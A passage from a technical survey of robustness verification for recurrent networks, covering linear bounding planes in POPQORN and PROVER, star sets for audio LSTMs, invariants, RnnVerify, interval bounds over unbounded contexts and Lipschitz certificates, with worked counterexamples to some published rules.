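Most LSTM verifiers avoid this growing set by keeping one lower and one upper plane per operation and working backwards. They start with the score difference $s_k - s_j$, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden state. To find its minimum, they replace every entry that has a positive weight by its lower plane and every entry with a negative weight by its upper plane. The result is a linear expression in earlier quantities, and they repeat the replacement until only the input readings are left. If reading $x_{i,t}$ ends up with the weight $a_{i,t}$, the minimum over an $L_\infty$ box is the expression's value for the undisturbed recording minus

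$$\sum_{i,t} \varepsilon_i\, |a_{i,t}|.$$

This takes no linear program, but the result depends on which plane the verifier kept. In the example $p - 2x$, the lower plane $x+y-1$ gives $y - x - 1$, whose minimum is −3, the correct value. The plane $3x+3y-9$ gives $x + 3y - 9$, whose minimum is −5. Both planes lie the same average distance below the product, so that distance does not determine which one is better for a given property.

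POPQORN, a verifier that Ko, Lyu and colleagues published in 2019, applied this approach to LSTMs. It bounds the combined operations $\sigma(x)\,y$ and $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ directly, each between two planes. The best plane for a combined operation is at least as tight as any obtained by bounding the curve first and the product second. But no formula gives the best plane, so POPQORN searches for it by numerical optimisation. Ryou, Chen and colleagues write in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) that the search is slow, because it runs for every operation in the network, and is not guaranteed to find the best plane. In Cert-RNN (2021), Du and colleagues replaced the search with explicit formulas, worked out case by case for different input ranges.

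### How PROVER fits a plane

Ryou and colleagues developed a verifier called PROVER that turns the search into a small linear program. For the operation $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, it first computes the ranges of $x$ and $y$ and picks 100 random points in the resulting rectangle. It then looks for the plane $Ax + By + C$ that lies as close as possible below the surface at those points:

$$\min_{A,B,C} \sum_{i} \big(\sigma(x_i)\tanh(y_i) - (A x_i + B y_i + C)\big), \qquad A x_i + B y_i + C \le \sigma(x_i)\tanh(y_i).$$

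The program has only three unknowns, so it is quick to solve. The plane may still rise above the surface between the sampled points, which would make the verifier unsound. PROVER corrects this by finding the point where the surface minus the plane is smallest. That point must be a corner of the rectangle, a stationary point on an edge, or a stationary point inside. In the interior, setting both partial derivatives to zero gives an equation of degree four in $\sigma(x)$, so there are only a few candidates to check. For $\sigma(x)\,y$, the difference has no interior minimum. PROVER then shifts the plane by the smallest difference, so that it touches the surface without crossing it. PROVER computes the upper plane the same way.

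Sampling therefore affects only how tight the planes are. With more samples, they approach the planes with the smallest possible average gap.

### Tuning the planes to the property

As the example with $p-2x$ showed, the plane with the smallest average gap may not be the one needed for a proof. PROVER therefore computes five candidate planes for each bound. One uses samples from the whole rectangle, and the other four use samples from the triangles on either side of its two diagonals. After correction, all five are valid over the whole rectangle, and so is any weighted average of them with positive weights that add up to one. PROVER adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the minimum of $s_k - s_j$ and stops as soon as that minimum is positive. Every intermediate choice of weights gives sound bounds, so the optimiser cannot produce a false proof, although it may fail to find a proof.

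Ryou and colleagues illustrate this on a single LSTM cell whose input lies between −1.2 and 1.2 and whose second output should always exceed its first. The planes with the smallest gaps give a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference, so the proof fails. The tuned planes give 0.01 and the proof succeeds. The true minimum is about 0.10, at the upper end of the input range. (The printed derivation contains misprints. It puts one cell entry between −0.79 and 0.62, for instance, although that entry reaches 0.77. Both final bounds are nevertheless below the true minimum, as they should be.)

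The comparison with POPQORN used an LSTM with 32 hidden units that read images of handwritten digits in seven slices, one per time step. The test disturbed one slice at a time in ten images to find the largest disturbance each method could prove harmless. PROVER's was larger than POPQORN's for every slice. For the first slice, whose errors pass through all later steps, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, while PROVER took 348 seconds with tuning and 65 without.

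Tuning helps most in networks with several layers. With images cut into four slices and all slices disturbed by up to 0.01, the untuned version proved 89% of images robust for one LSTM layer, 73% for two and 65% for three. The tuned version proved 91%, 92% and 95% for the same networks. Ryou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks give the optimiser more planes to adjust. Longer sequences are harder for both versions. With one layer and seven slices, the tuned version proved only 63% of images robust.

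### Audio preprocessing

Speech classification software usually cuts the audio signal into short frames and computes the energy in several frequency bands before passing the result to the classifier. To prove robustness to noise at the microphone, the verifier must carry the perturbation set through these calculations.

Most of the audio preprocessing steps are linear. The software subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, weights the samples in a frame by a bell-shaped curve, and applies a Fourier transform, which splits the sound into frequencies. Then it squares the results, adds them up within each band, and takes the logarithm. PROVER computes the linear steps exactly and bounds the square and the logarithm, each with one line above and one below.

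The lower linear bound on the square can drop below zero, where the logarithm is undefined. Suppose $x$ lies between 0.2 and 1. The tangent to $x^2$ at the midpoint is $1.2x - 0.36$, which is −0.12 at $x=0.2$. PROVER would choose a flatter tangent, close to $0.8x - 0.16$, which is zero at $x=0.2$ and positive for larger $x$. In practice, it keeps the line slightly above zero to allow for rounding.

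The lines keep each band's energy linked to the sound samples it came from. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the lines with plain intervals, the share of spoken digits that untuned PROVER proved robust fell from 86% to 61% at the smallest noise level and from 70% to 20% at a higher one.

### Speech and motion sensors

The digit recordings come from six speakers. The classifier has two LSTM layers with 32 units each and an accuracy of 83.6%, and the team tested 100 recordings that it classified correctly. A second classifier, which has two layers of 50 units and 80% accuracy, distinguishes 35 spoken words. With tuning, PROVER proved 75% of the word recordings robust at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. This test was slower than the one on digits because the verifier had to compare the correct word with 34 others for each recording.

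These decibel figures compare the largest permitted error in any sample with the loudest sample of the recording:

$$20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |s_i|}.$$

At −90 decibels, the smallest level in the digit test, each sample may be wrong by about 1/31,600 of the peak. Audio files usually store samples as 16-bit numbers, whose smallest step is 1/32,768 of full scale, so the permitted error is about one rounding step even in a recording that uses the full range. For the 35-word classifier, the permitted error is between a tenth and a third of a step. The digit test goes up to −70 decibels, or about ten steps, where tuning doubled the number of proofs. A fairly clean recording could still have noise at a hundredth of the peak (−40 decibels), which is more than 300 times the error at −90 decibels.

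The proofs cover the worst combination of errors across the roughly 3,000 samples in each digit recording, and the classifiers may well tolerate much louder random noise. But the proofs do not show that a voice-controlled device works reliably in a room with background noise.

The motion-sensor test is closer to a safety application. A smartphone records acceleration and rotation 50 times a second, and the network decides which of six activities the wearer is performing. The network has four LSTM layers of 256 units each and an accuracy of 88%. If its half-second windows do not overlap, a six-second recording gives 12 time steps and almost 37,000 products to bound. PROVER could still analyse the network, and tuning increased the number of proofs at every noise level, though Ryou and colleagues show the percentages only in a graph. The analysis took less time than for the speech classifiers,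 which they attribute to the small number of rival classes.

### Splitting curves and products

When the best available planes are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases, proves each separately, and divides again where a proof fails. One split at zero removes the error completely for a ReLU, but splitting only reduces the error for a curve or product. In the example with both factors between 1 and 3, splitting the range of $x$ at 2 reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5. Halving a short stretch of a curve cuts the error of a chord to about a quarter.

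The verifier has to choose which operation to split and where. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues describe in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2025), handles functions such as sigmoid and tanh as well as the products in an LSTM. It estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound and looks up good split points in a precomputed table.

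Lin and Hong (2026) point out in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* that an early split in a recurrent network tightens the bounds on every later hidden state. Their method starts from POPQORN's bounds. If these do not prove a recording robust, it takes the neurons whose input range includes zero and ranks them by SHAP score, an estimate of how much each hidden value contributes to the score of the correct class. It then splits the five highest-ranked neurons in order of time. For each split, it computes the remaining time steps once with the neuron's input at or above zero and once with it at or below zero. Splitting every case on all five neurons takes at most 31 splits and produces at most 32 final cases, all of which must pass.

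Lin and Hong split each curve in an LSTM at the point that minimizes the total area between its upper and lower bounding lines, because splitting at zero has no special advantage for these curves.

The main tests used simple recurrent networks and 50 inputs per setting. Lin and Hong increased the permitted disturbance in steps of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, then counted how many inputs became verifiable at that level with the splits. The table shows the results for 64 hidden units, where the original bounds eventually failed on all 50 inputs.

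| Data | Time steps | Rescued, ReLU | Rescued, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| | 12 | 26 | 15 |
| | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes (MNIST) | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| | 35 | 6 | 4 |
| | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| | 45 | 3 | 6 |

An input counts as rescued if the proof succeeds even one step of 0.001 beyond the point that the original bounds reached, so the gain may be very small. The gains also shrink as sequences get longer, because five neurons account for a smaller share of the total error.

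The LSTM test used small networks with 4 to 32 hidden units on images of digits. With two time steps, the splits succeeded on 112 of the 176 inputs where the original bounds failed. With seven, they succeeded on 42 of 200. Seven steps is short for a sensor recording. The photographs and digit images have no time axis, so Lin and Hong reshaped them into sequences. The pen strokes have a natural order, but they are drawings of digits, not sensor signals.

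Splitting slowed verification in every setting, and it added more time for tanh than for ReLU because the verifier has to compute new lines for every tanh neuron in each case. SHAP scores took longer to compute for longer sequences, but the method computes them only once per input, and most of the extra time went into checking the cases.

The method probably misses some proofs for two reasons. First, it compares the lower bound of the correct class's score with the upper bounds of the other scores, a test that can fail even when the class never changes. PROVER avoids this by bounding the difference between the scores. Second, each case still allows every input in the perturbation set, including those that belong to the other case. A split star set excludes them because the new constraint applies to its predicate variables.

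### Star sets for audio classifiers

Pal and Johnson set out to extend star sets to LSTMs and tested three audio classifiers. The first distinguishes white, brown and pink noise, which differ in how their energy is spread across frequencies. They generated 1,000 half-second signals of each kind and trained an LSTM on two features, the centre and the slope of the sound's spectrum over time. The network classified all test signals correctly.

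The other two classifiers use recordings in which nine men pronounce two Japanese vowels in succession. Each recording has 7 to 29 time steps, with 12 coefficients per step. The nine classes must be the speakers, since there are only two vowels, although Pal and Johnson call the classes vowels. An LSTM correctly classified 93.51% of 370 test recordings, and a network with convolutional layers before the LSTM correctly classified 96.49%.

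The disturbances range from 50 to 90% of the mean. The table gives percentage robustness (PR) for disturbances at all time steps. For the noise signals, PR was the same whether Pal and Johnson disturbed one feature or both.

| Noise, % of mean | Noise signals | Speakers, LSTM, one feature | Speakers, LSTM, all features | Speakers, convolution + LSTM, one feature | Speakers, convolution + LSTM, all features |
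|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.33 | 68.21 | 74.86 | 49.13 | 65.89 |
| 60 | 71.67 | 60.40 | 50.29 | 40.75 | 43.64 |
| 70 | 25.67 | 50.29 | 27.17 | 34.68 | 18.78 |
| 80 | 12.33 | 43.93 | 13.01 | 30.63 | 3.17 |
| 90 | 8.33 | 39.02 | 8.38 | 26.58 | 0 |

Disturbing a single time step lowered PR much less. For the noise signals, PR fell from 98% at the lowest disturbance level to 63.33% at the highest. For the speakers, it stayed at 100% with the LSTM and at about 97% with the combined network.

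All the speaker percentages fit a total of 346 recordings, the number that the LSTM classified correctly. This is the wrong total for the combined network, which classified 357 correctly. Pal and Johnson may have reused the LSTM's list of recordings, some of which the combined network probably misclassifies without any noise. That would explain why roughly ten recordings fail at every noise level, even when only one reading changes.

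### A product rule that leaves out possible values

To pass a star set through an LSTM, Pal and Johnson need the entry-by-entry product of two star sets. They state that it is again a star set. In general it isn't. Take two line segments in the plane, each from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Multiplying points of one by points of the other can give $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but never the point halfway between them. That would take two numbers $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1 with

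$$st = 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad (1-s)(1-t) = 0.5.$$

Together these equations require $s+t = 1$, so $st$ is at most 0.25. The product is therefore not a convex set, and a star set, which must be convex, cannot represent it exactly.

An over-approximation would still be sound, but the printed rule does not give one. It multiplies the two centres and keeps the basis vectors of both sets unchanged. Suppose the factors are $2+\alpha$ and $2+\beta$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between −1 and 1, so that both lie between 1 and 3. Their product is

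$$(2+\alpha)(2+\beta) = 4 + 2\alpha + 2\beta + \alpha\beta,$$

which ranges from 1 to 9. The printed rule gives $4 + \alpha + \beta$, which ranges from 2 to 6. It omits $\alpha\beta$ and also fails to multiply each basis vector by the other set's centre. A verifier that used it could report "robust" although an output between 6 and 9 changes the class. The McCormick bounds for the same factors give the correct range of 1 to 9.

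In the later dissertation, Pal replaces this rule with one that multiplies the basis vectors of the two sets with each other. For the same example, the new rule gives $4 + \alpha$, a range from 3 to 5, which is even further from the correct result.

### What the verifier may have computed

The dissertation also describes a faster procedure that needs no product rule. It runs the LSTM once on the lower limits of all readings and once on the upper limits, and takes the two results as the limits of the output. Pal calls this an over-approximation, but it would be one only if every output rose whenever any reading rose. A single LSTM cell can violate this. Starting from an empty cell state, with all weights equal to 1 and no constants, it computes

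$$c_1 = \sigma(x)\tanh(x).$$

$c_1$ is −0.05 at $x = -3$ and 0 at $x = 0$, but it falls to −0.21 near $x = -0.9$, so the procedure misses more than three quarters of the range of $c_1$. With several readings, it also never tests an input in which one reading rises and another falls.

It is uncertain which procedure produced the published percentages, because Pal and Johnson call their analysis "exact" while Pal calls it "over-approximate", yet both give the same tables. At 50% noise, the LSTM passed 236 recordings when the first feature was disturbed and 259 when all features were. An exact analysis could not produce this result if the noise has the same size in both tests, since the inputs allowed when all features are disturbed would include every input allowed when only the first is. The gap is larger for the combined network, which passed 170 recordings with the first feature disturbed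 and 228 with all features disturbed.

The scaling of the noise may be the cause. If the researchers used the first feature's own mean in one test and the mean of all 12 coefficients in the other, the first feature may have received less noise when they disturbed everything. Neither set would then contain the other.

The two-run procedure would be another explanation, because its results need not get wider when the input set does. It would also explain why the LSTM speaker classifier's run times did not increase with the number of disturbed readings, since running a network twice takes the same time however many readings change. At 50% noise, the total time was 1.04 seconds with all features and steps disturbed, up to 348 readings per recording, and 1.15 seconds with one reading disturbed. The graphs show times about a hundred times longer, but they don't show an increase either. In the battery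 experiment, by contrast, disturbing all features at all steps took about fifty times as long as disturbing one reading. The two-run procedure is therefore the more likely cause, though only the code behind the experiments can confirm it.

If the experiments used either the printed product rule or the two-run procedure, the "robust" verdicts are not proofs, and PR is no longer a lower bound on the share of robust recordings. On the tool's home page (VeriVITAL, *NNV*), NNV's developers describe its analysis as "sound" and list LSTM among the supported layers, but the reference page (VeriVITAL, *Layer Types*) gives no method for bounding the LSTM layer's output. Anyone who wants to use NNV for an LSTM should first check in the code how it computes these bounds.

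The faults lie in these particular rules, not in star sets generally. *StarV*, a newer verification tool by Tran, Choi and colleagues, encloses the combined gate operations geometrically and adds the result to a star set. In their test on an LSTM that reads digit images in two time steps, it proved as many cases robust as auto_LiRPA, an established library for linear bounds, and more at larger disturbances. POPQORN proved the fewest. The speaker recordings have up to 29 steps, so a sound analysis may prove far fewer of them robust than the published tables suggest.

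## Bounds for sequences of any length

A monitor that takes one reading per second collects about 2.6 million readings in a month. The step-by-step methods described so far stop at a fixed length, so their proofs cover only the beginning of such a recording. A bound for any length requires a property of the network's update rule that holds at every step.

### When errors settle

For the single hidden unit from before, $h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with each reading wrong by at most $e$, the largest possible error $r_t$ in the hidden state follows

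$$r_t = |w|\,r_{t-1} + e.$$

For $w = 0.5$ and $e = 0.1$, starting from a hidden state without error, $r_t$ is 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and approaches

$$\frac{e}{1-|w|} = 0.2.$$

For $w = 1.1$ it grows without limit.

In the first case, the range from −0.2 to 0.2 is an invariant set for the error, meaning that it contains the starting value and no permitted input leads out of it. The error starts at 0, and if its magnitude is at most 0.2 at one step, it is at most $0.5 \cdot 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2$ at the next. By induction, the bound holds at every step. It still holds if a ReLU or tanh is added, because neither function increases the distance between two values. A monitor can therefore compare the gap between the two highest scores with a fixed error bound at every step, without running a verifier again.

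For several linear hidden units with $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, proves the corresponding bound

$$r_t \le \delta\,\lVert B \rVert\,\frac{1-\lVert A \rVert^t}{1-\lVert A \rVert} \le \frac{\delta\,\lVert B \rVert}{1-\lVert A \rVert}.$$

Each input value may be wrong by up to $\delta$. The largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$, written $\lVert A \rVert$, must be below 1. Thapliyal trained two small classifiers to recognise toxic comments, one with a penalty that pushed $\lVert A \rVert$ below 1. With the penalty, the proof succeeded for 59% of correctly classified comments at $\delta = 0.0001$ and 26% at $\delta = 0.001$. Without it, the figures were 41% and 0.3%.

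The comments had at most 64 words, and $\lVert A \rVert$ was 0.999, so the formula bounds the error at about $62\,\delta\lVert B \rVert$ after 64 steps but $1{,}000\,\delta\lVert B \rVert$ in the long run. Far fewer comments might therefore pass if the length were unlimited.

Thapliyal also states that errors grow without limit whenever $\lVert A \rVert$ is 1 or more, but this is not true in general. Suppose the first of two units takes twice the second unit's previous value, and the second does not depend on any previous values. Then $\lVert A \rVert = 2$, yet every error disappears after two steps. The condition $\lVert A \rVert < 1$ is therefore sufficient for a bound but not necessary.

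### Searching for an invariant

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in systems controlled by ReLU networks in two ways. One search starts with the possible initial states and repeatedly adds the states reachable from them, until a step adds nothing new. The other starts with all states and applies the update repeatedly, until every remaining state satisfies the property. Either search may run forever, so the program stops after a preset number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide every property of such systems over unlimited time.

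A small example from their paper shows why the recurrent weight alone does not settle the matter. With two inputs between 0 and 1 and $z_0 = 0$, the network computes

$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big).$$

The value of $z_t$ is always 0, because both terms depend on the same inputs and $x_2 - x_1$ is never larger than $x_1 + x_2$. The set that contains only 0 is therefore an invariant, and a verifier can find it if it analyses the single step exactly. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, so it allows the first to be 1 while the second is 0. Because the recurrent weight is 1, the resulting upper bound on $z_t$ rises by 1 at every step.

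### RnnVerify: bounds that grow with time

Jacoby and colleagues explain how RnnVerify finds its time-dependent bounds using a small example,

$$h_t = \max(0,\; h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

with inputs between −3 and 3, and the claim is that the output, which equals $h_t$, stays below 16 for five steps. The tool works in three stages.

1. It guesses a bound on the stored value, for example $h_{t-1} \le 3(t-1)$.
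2. It checks the guess by induction. The bound holds at $t = 1$, where the stored value is 0. If it holds at step $t$, then $h_t \le 3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the bound for the next step. RnnVerify leaves this check to Marabou.
3. It builds a "snapshot" of the network, a single copy in which the stored value and the time are ordinary inputs, and adds the bound as a constraint. With $t$ between 1 and 5, the stored value is at most 12 and the output at most 15, so the claim holds.

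RnnVerify loosens the guessed bound if the induction fails, and tightens it if the induction succeeds but the final check fails. For a single hidden unit, this is a binary search for the slope of the bound. In a layer with several units, each unit's bound depends on the others, so the tool finds the slopes together by mixed-integer programming. If the final check fails even with the best slopes, the result is inconclusive.

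The method assumes ReLU activations and a hidden state that starts at zero. The limits on the inputs must be the same at every step or change linearly with time. Every query specifies a maximum length, and the mixed-integer program includes every step up to that maximum. RnnVerify's proofs therefore hold only up to that maximum. The snapshot is the same size regardless of the maximum, which is why a query over 180 steps took only 2.5 seconds.

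In the example, the induction works for every $t$, but the bound keeps rising and no longer proves the claim at step 6. The bound is accurate there, since six inputs of 3 add up to 18. A rising line is a poor bound, however, when the hidden state settles. An example is $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with readings between 0.9 and 1.1. Starting from zero, the hidden state never exceeds 2.2. RnnVerify's upper bound has to be a straight line through zero, and the lowest valid one rises by 1.1 per step, reaching 110 after 100 steps. A constant bound of 2.2 would pass the same induction check and hold for every $t$.

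Jacoby and colleagues found that their bounds get looser in this way, even though the neurons' values usually change little over time. For the network with two recurrent layers of four units, the number of inputs proved robust fell from 25 out of 25 at six steps to 9 at seven. These counts rely on the tool's verdicts, and Tran and colleagues' counterexamples cast doubt on its verdicts for a smaller network. The difficulty is general, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes precise invariants for nonlinear networks as hard to compute and the results as often conservative.

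### Intervals over an unlimited history

Some newer recurrent networks have a simpler update, for which plain interval arithmetic can work over any length. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study networks whose hidden units each follow

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1.$$

Some recent designs for long sequences, including Mamba, minGRU and the real-valued form of S4D, compute the decay $a_t$ and the new content $u_t$ from recent readings and never from the hidden state. Each unit's update does not depend on the previous values of other units, and multiplying by a non-negative decay keeps values in order. The smallest and largest values are therefore enough to compute the next range, and intervals lose no precision from one step to the next. They can still lose precision within a step, when the verifier bounds $a_t$ and $u_t$.

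Suppose $a_t$ lies within $a_r$ of a central value $a_c$, and $u_t$ within $u_r$ of $u_c$. The interval for the hidden state then settles around

$$c^* = \frac{u_c}{1-a_c} \quad \text{with radius} \quad r^* = \frac{a_r\,|c^*| + u_r}{1-(a_c+a_r)}.$$

With a fixed decay of 0.5 and new content between 0.9 and 1.1, this gives the interval 2 ± 0.2, as in the scalar case. If noise can also move the decay between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval widens to 2 ± 0.75. The interval is invariant, so no later reading within the limits can move the hidden state out of it.

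Xie and Alanwar extend this to multi-layer networks whose input is a repeating pattern followed by the stretch to classify. The noise may differ in every repetition. One theorem bounds the scores in the limit of infinitely many repetitions but does not apply to any finite number. A second gives a single bound that holds for any number of repetitions, including zero. Because the centre of the interval always lies between its starting value of 0 and $c^*$, the theorem can enclose all the intervals that can occur between them. The amount of computation depends on the length of the pattern, not on how often it repeats. For sensor data, the closest equivalent would be readings from a machine that repeats the same cycle.

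Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are far too wide when a network's hidden units feed into each other. Xie and Alanwar give an example of two such units with weights of 0.6 and −0.6, much like the earlier pair whose interval failed to shrink. If each reading can be wrong by $\varepsilon$, the true error always stays below $4.7\,\varepsilon$, while the interval's radius passes $200{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon$ after 100 steps. LSTMs can have the same problem. The paper constructs an LSTM with two hidden units whose true range shrinks to a point as the noise goes to zero, but the interval for its output settles at a width of at least 0.94, out of a possible 2, for any nonzero noise. Whether some other set of fixed size could bound LSTMs over unlimited time is an open question.

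The experiments classified film reviews of up to 512 words, not sensor data, using networks with two layers of width 64. With ordinary training and errors of only $10^{-8}$, the limit theorem certified between 84% and 93.5% of the reviews, while the theorem that covers every number of repetitions certified at most 0.5%.

Xie and Alanwar then included the second certificate in the training objective and allowed synonym substitutions. A minGRU network trained this way, with a limit on how long its units could retain information, classified 83.7% of reviews correctly. Its classification provably stayed correct for 72.2% of them after any number of repetitions, only 2.8 points fewer than with no history. Mamba did worse, and two of its three training runs fell below 78% accuracy.

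A third certificate covers any history made up of words from a given list. When the list contained one word, it worked for 76% of reviews with minGRU and 86% with Mamba, but it worked for none when the list contained eight. A monitor whose past inputs vary would be closer to the eight-word case.

The same study found a trap in robust training on short recordings. In Mamba and minGRU, a slow unit also takes in new content slowly, roughly as in

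$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + (1-a)\,x_t.$$

If every reading is too high by $e$, the hidden state is wrong by $e(1-a^t)$ after $t$ steps. For $a = 0.9999$, the error is 5% of $e$ after 512 steps, but it approaches $e$ as the sequence gets longer. Training can therefore make a network look less sensitive to noise by slowing its units down, but the sensitivity returns on longer sequences.

### Lipschitz bounds and the certified radius

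A Lipschitz constant limits a network's sensitivity at every input at once. The scores $s$ have Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\lVert s(x') - s(x) \rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The difference between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2$. If the winning class leads by a margin $m$, the class cannot change as long as

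$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, recommend a test of this kind because it takes so little computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that once $L$ is known, certifying a new recording requires only running the network on it. This is an advantage over proofs that start afresh for each recording. However, $L$ has to cover the most sensitive input anywhere, so it may be far too pessimistic for a typical one.

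The radius limits the total error over the whole recording. For $m = 1$ and $L = 2$, the radius is 0.35. If all 510 readings of an engine recording can be wrong by the same amount, that amount must be below 0.016. With the same $L$ and margin, the limit per reading is a tenth as large for a recording 100 times as long.

Even an $L$ that does not depend on sequence length gives no useful guarantee against noise that never stops. For the hidden unit with $w = 0.5$, $L$ is at most 1.155 at any length. After 10,000 steps with errors of 0.1, the Euclidean norm of the input error is 10, so the bound on the hidden-state error is 11.5, although the true maximum is 0.2. Measuring both the input error and the hidden-state error by their largest value at any step gives a constant of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ and the correct bound of 0.2.

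### RNN-SDP

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute Lipschitz constants for recurrent networks with a method called RNN-SDP. It unrolls the network over $N$ steps and compares two runs with different inputs. The slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input differs by $\Delta v$ between the runs and its output by $\Delta\varphi$, then

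$$\Delta\varphi\,(\Delta\varphi - \Delta v) \le 0.$$

RNN-SDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative weight and adds them up. It then looks for the smallest $L^2$ for which the sum implies the Lipschitz condition. The inequalities and the Lipschitz condition are all quadratic in the differences between the two runs, so the implication holds if a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising $L^2$ under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers can handle efficiently.

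Each program covers one sequence length and only the output after the last step. To cover all lengths up to $N$, Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve $N$ programs and take the largest result. The bound depends on length and does not apply to sequences longer than $N$.

RNN-SDP was tested on a regression task, with 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. A gradient-ascent search for pairs of inputs that the network drives as far apart as possible gave a lower limit on the true constant. RNN-SDP's bound was less than 1% above this limit at length 1 and about 30% above it for long sequences. Ten million random samples found much lower sensitivities than the directed search, especially for long sequences, so random testing would have made the networks look safer than they are.

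The constants were highest for very short sequences and levelled off after about ten steps. This is because RNN-SDP treats the initial hidden state as another uncertain input, and an error there affects the first output strongly and then fades. Many analyses assume a known starting state, but a monitor that restarts often, with only an estimate of its hidden state, never gets past these sensitive first steps. Hamelbeck and Schiffer left the first 25 steps of each sequence out of the training loss, so training did not reward accurate predictions right after a start. This may have raised the constants for short sequences.

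For these networks, it is easy to prove a bound for sequences of any length, which a curve that levels off up to length 100 does not do. The networks were trained until $\lVert W \rVert_2$, the largest factor by which the recurrent matrix $W$ can stretch a vector, was below 1. Since tanh does not increase differences, the scalar argument applies with $\lVert W \rVert_2$ in place of $|w|$. The resulting bound is probably looser than the semidefinite program's result at any one length.

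### Forgetting and long patterns

The factor $1/(1-|w|)$ limits how much a unit can amplify a lasting error, and it is also roughly the number of steps over which an input affects the unit's state. A network with a short memory is therefore easy to bound, but it may miss patterns that span many steps.

Suppose a linear unit with $w$ between 0 and 1 has to detect whether a spike of height $s$ occurred $n$ steps ago. By now the spike contributes $s\,w^n$, while noise can shift the hidden state by up to $e/(1-w)$ in either direction. The unit can reliably tell the two cases apart only if

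$$\frac{e}{s} < \frac{w^n\,(1-w)}{2}.$$

The best choice is $w = n/(n+1)$. Even then, the noise must stay below 1.8% of the spike's height for $n = 10$ and below 0.18% for $n = 100$. A pattern that lasts for all $n$ steps is much easier to detect, because it adds up in the hidden state just as the noise does.

Nonlinear units can avoid this trade-off. The unit $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ has a recurrent weight of 2, so it fails the condition for fading errors. Yet without input it settles near either 0.96 or −0.96. If the input is only noise of up to 0.1, the range from 0.94 to 0.97 is invariant, and so is its mirror image below zero. The unit can therefore store one bit indefinitely, and one step of interval arithmetic proves it. Before the unit settles, while its state is near zero, a small error roughly doubles at every step. A Lipschitz constant has to cover this region too, so it would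 not reflect how stable the unit is near ±0.96.

*Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (2023) reports that, in tests on heartbeat recordings with five classes, networks with lower Lipschitz bounds were more robust but less accurate. These networks are convolutional and have no hidden state, so forgetting cannot explain their loss of accuracy.

Xie and Alanwar tested memory more directly. In some networks, they limited each unit's time constant, roughly the number of words it remembers, to 512. The certified networks with this limit retained no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 words of neutral text in any of three training runs. A minGRU network trained without the limit still retained a trace in two of three runs. A network that retains no trace of distant inputs is easy to certify against changes to them.

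On a separate task that required memory, all three Mamba runs and all three minGRU runs kept their certificates for any number of repetitions under a looser limit of 2,048 steps, twice the span the task needed. They also stayed within five percentage points of the memory performance of networks trained without the limit. No other setting achieved both. The designer of a monitor would therefore need to know how long the relevant patterns last before choosing how quickly the network may forget.

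## Timing changes and random noise

The proofs described so far assume a limit on the error in each reading and cover the worst combination of errors within that limit. This approach is poorly suited to timing shifts and random noise, which are both common. When a recording starts one sample late, individual readings can change a lot even though the signal keeps its shape. When errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel out, so the worst combination almost never occurs. Researchers have developed other guarantees for both cases, but these rest on different assumptions, and two of the published formulas contain mistakes.

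### Dynamic time warping

Take a short pulse $x$ and a copy $z$ that arrives one step later and is slightly taller:

$$x = (0,\,2,\,0,\,0), \qquad z = (0,\,0,\,2.1,\,0).$$

The $L_\infty$ distance between $x$ and $z$ is 2.1, which is more than the height of the original pulse. A box around $x$ that is wide enough to include $z$ also includes a flat line with no pulse.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets each reading match one or more readings of the other series. The matching starts with the two first readings, ends with the two last, never goes backwards and leaves no reading out. The DTW distance is the smallest possible sum of differences between matched readings. For the two pulses, the best alignment is:

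| Reading of $x$ | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_2 = 2$ | $x_3 = 0$ | $x_4 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of $z$ | $z_1 = 0$ | $z_2 = 0$ | $z_3 = 2.1$ | $z_4 = 0$ | $z_4 = 0$ |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

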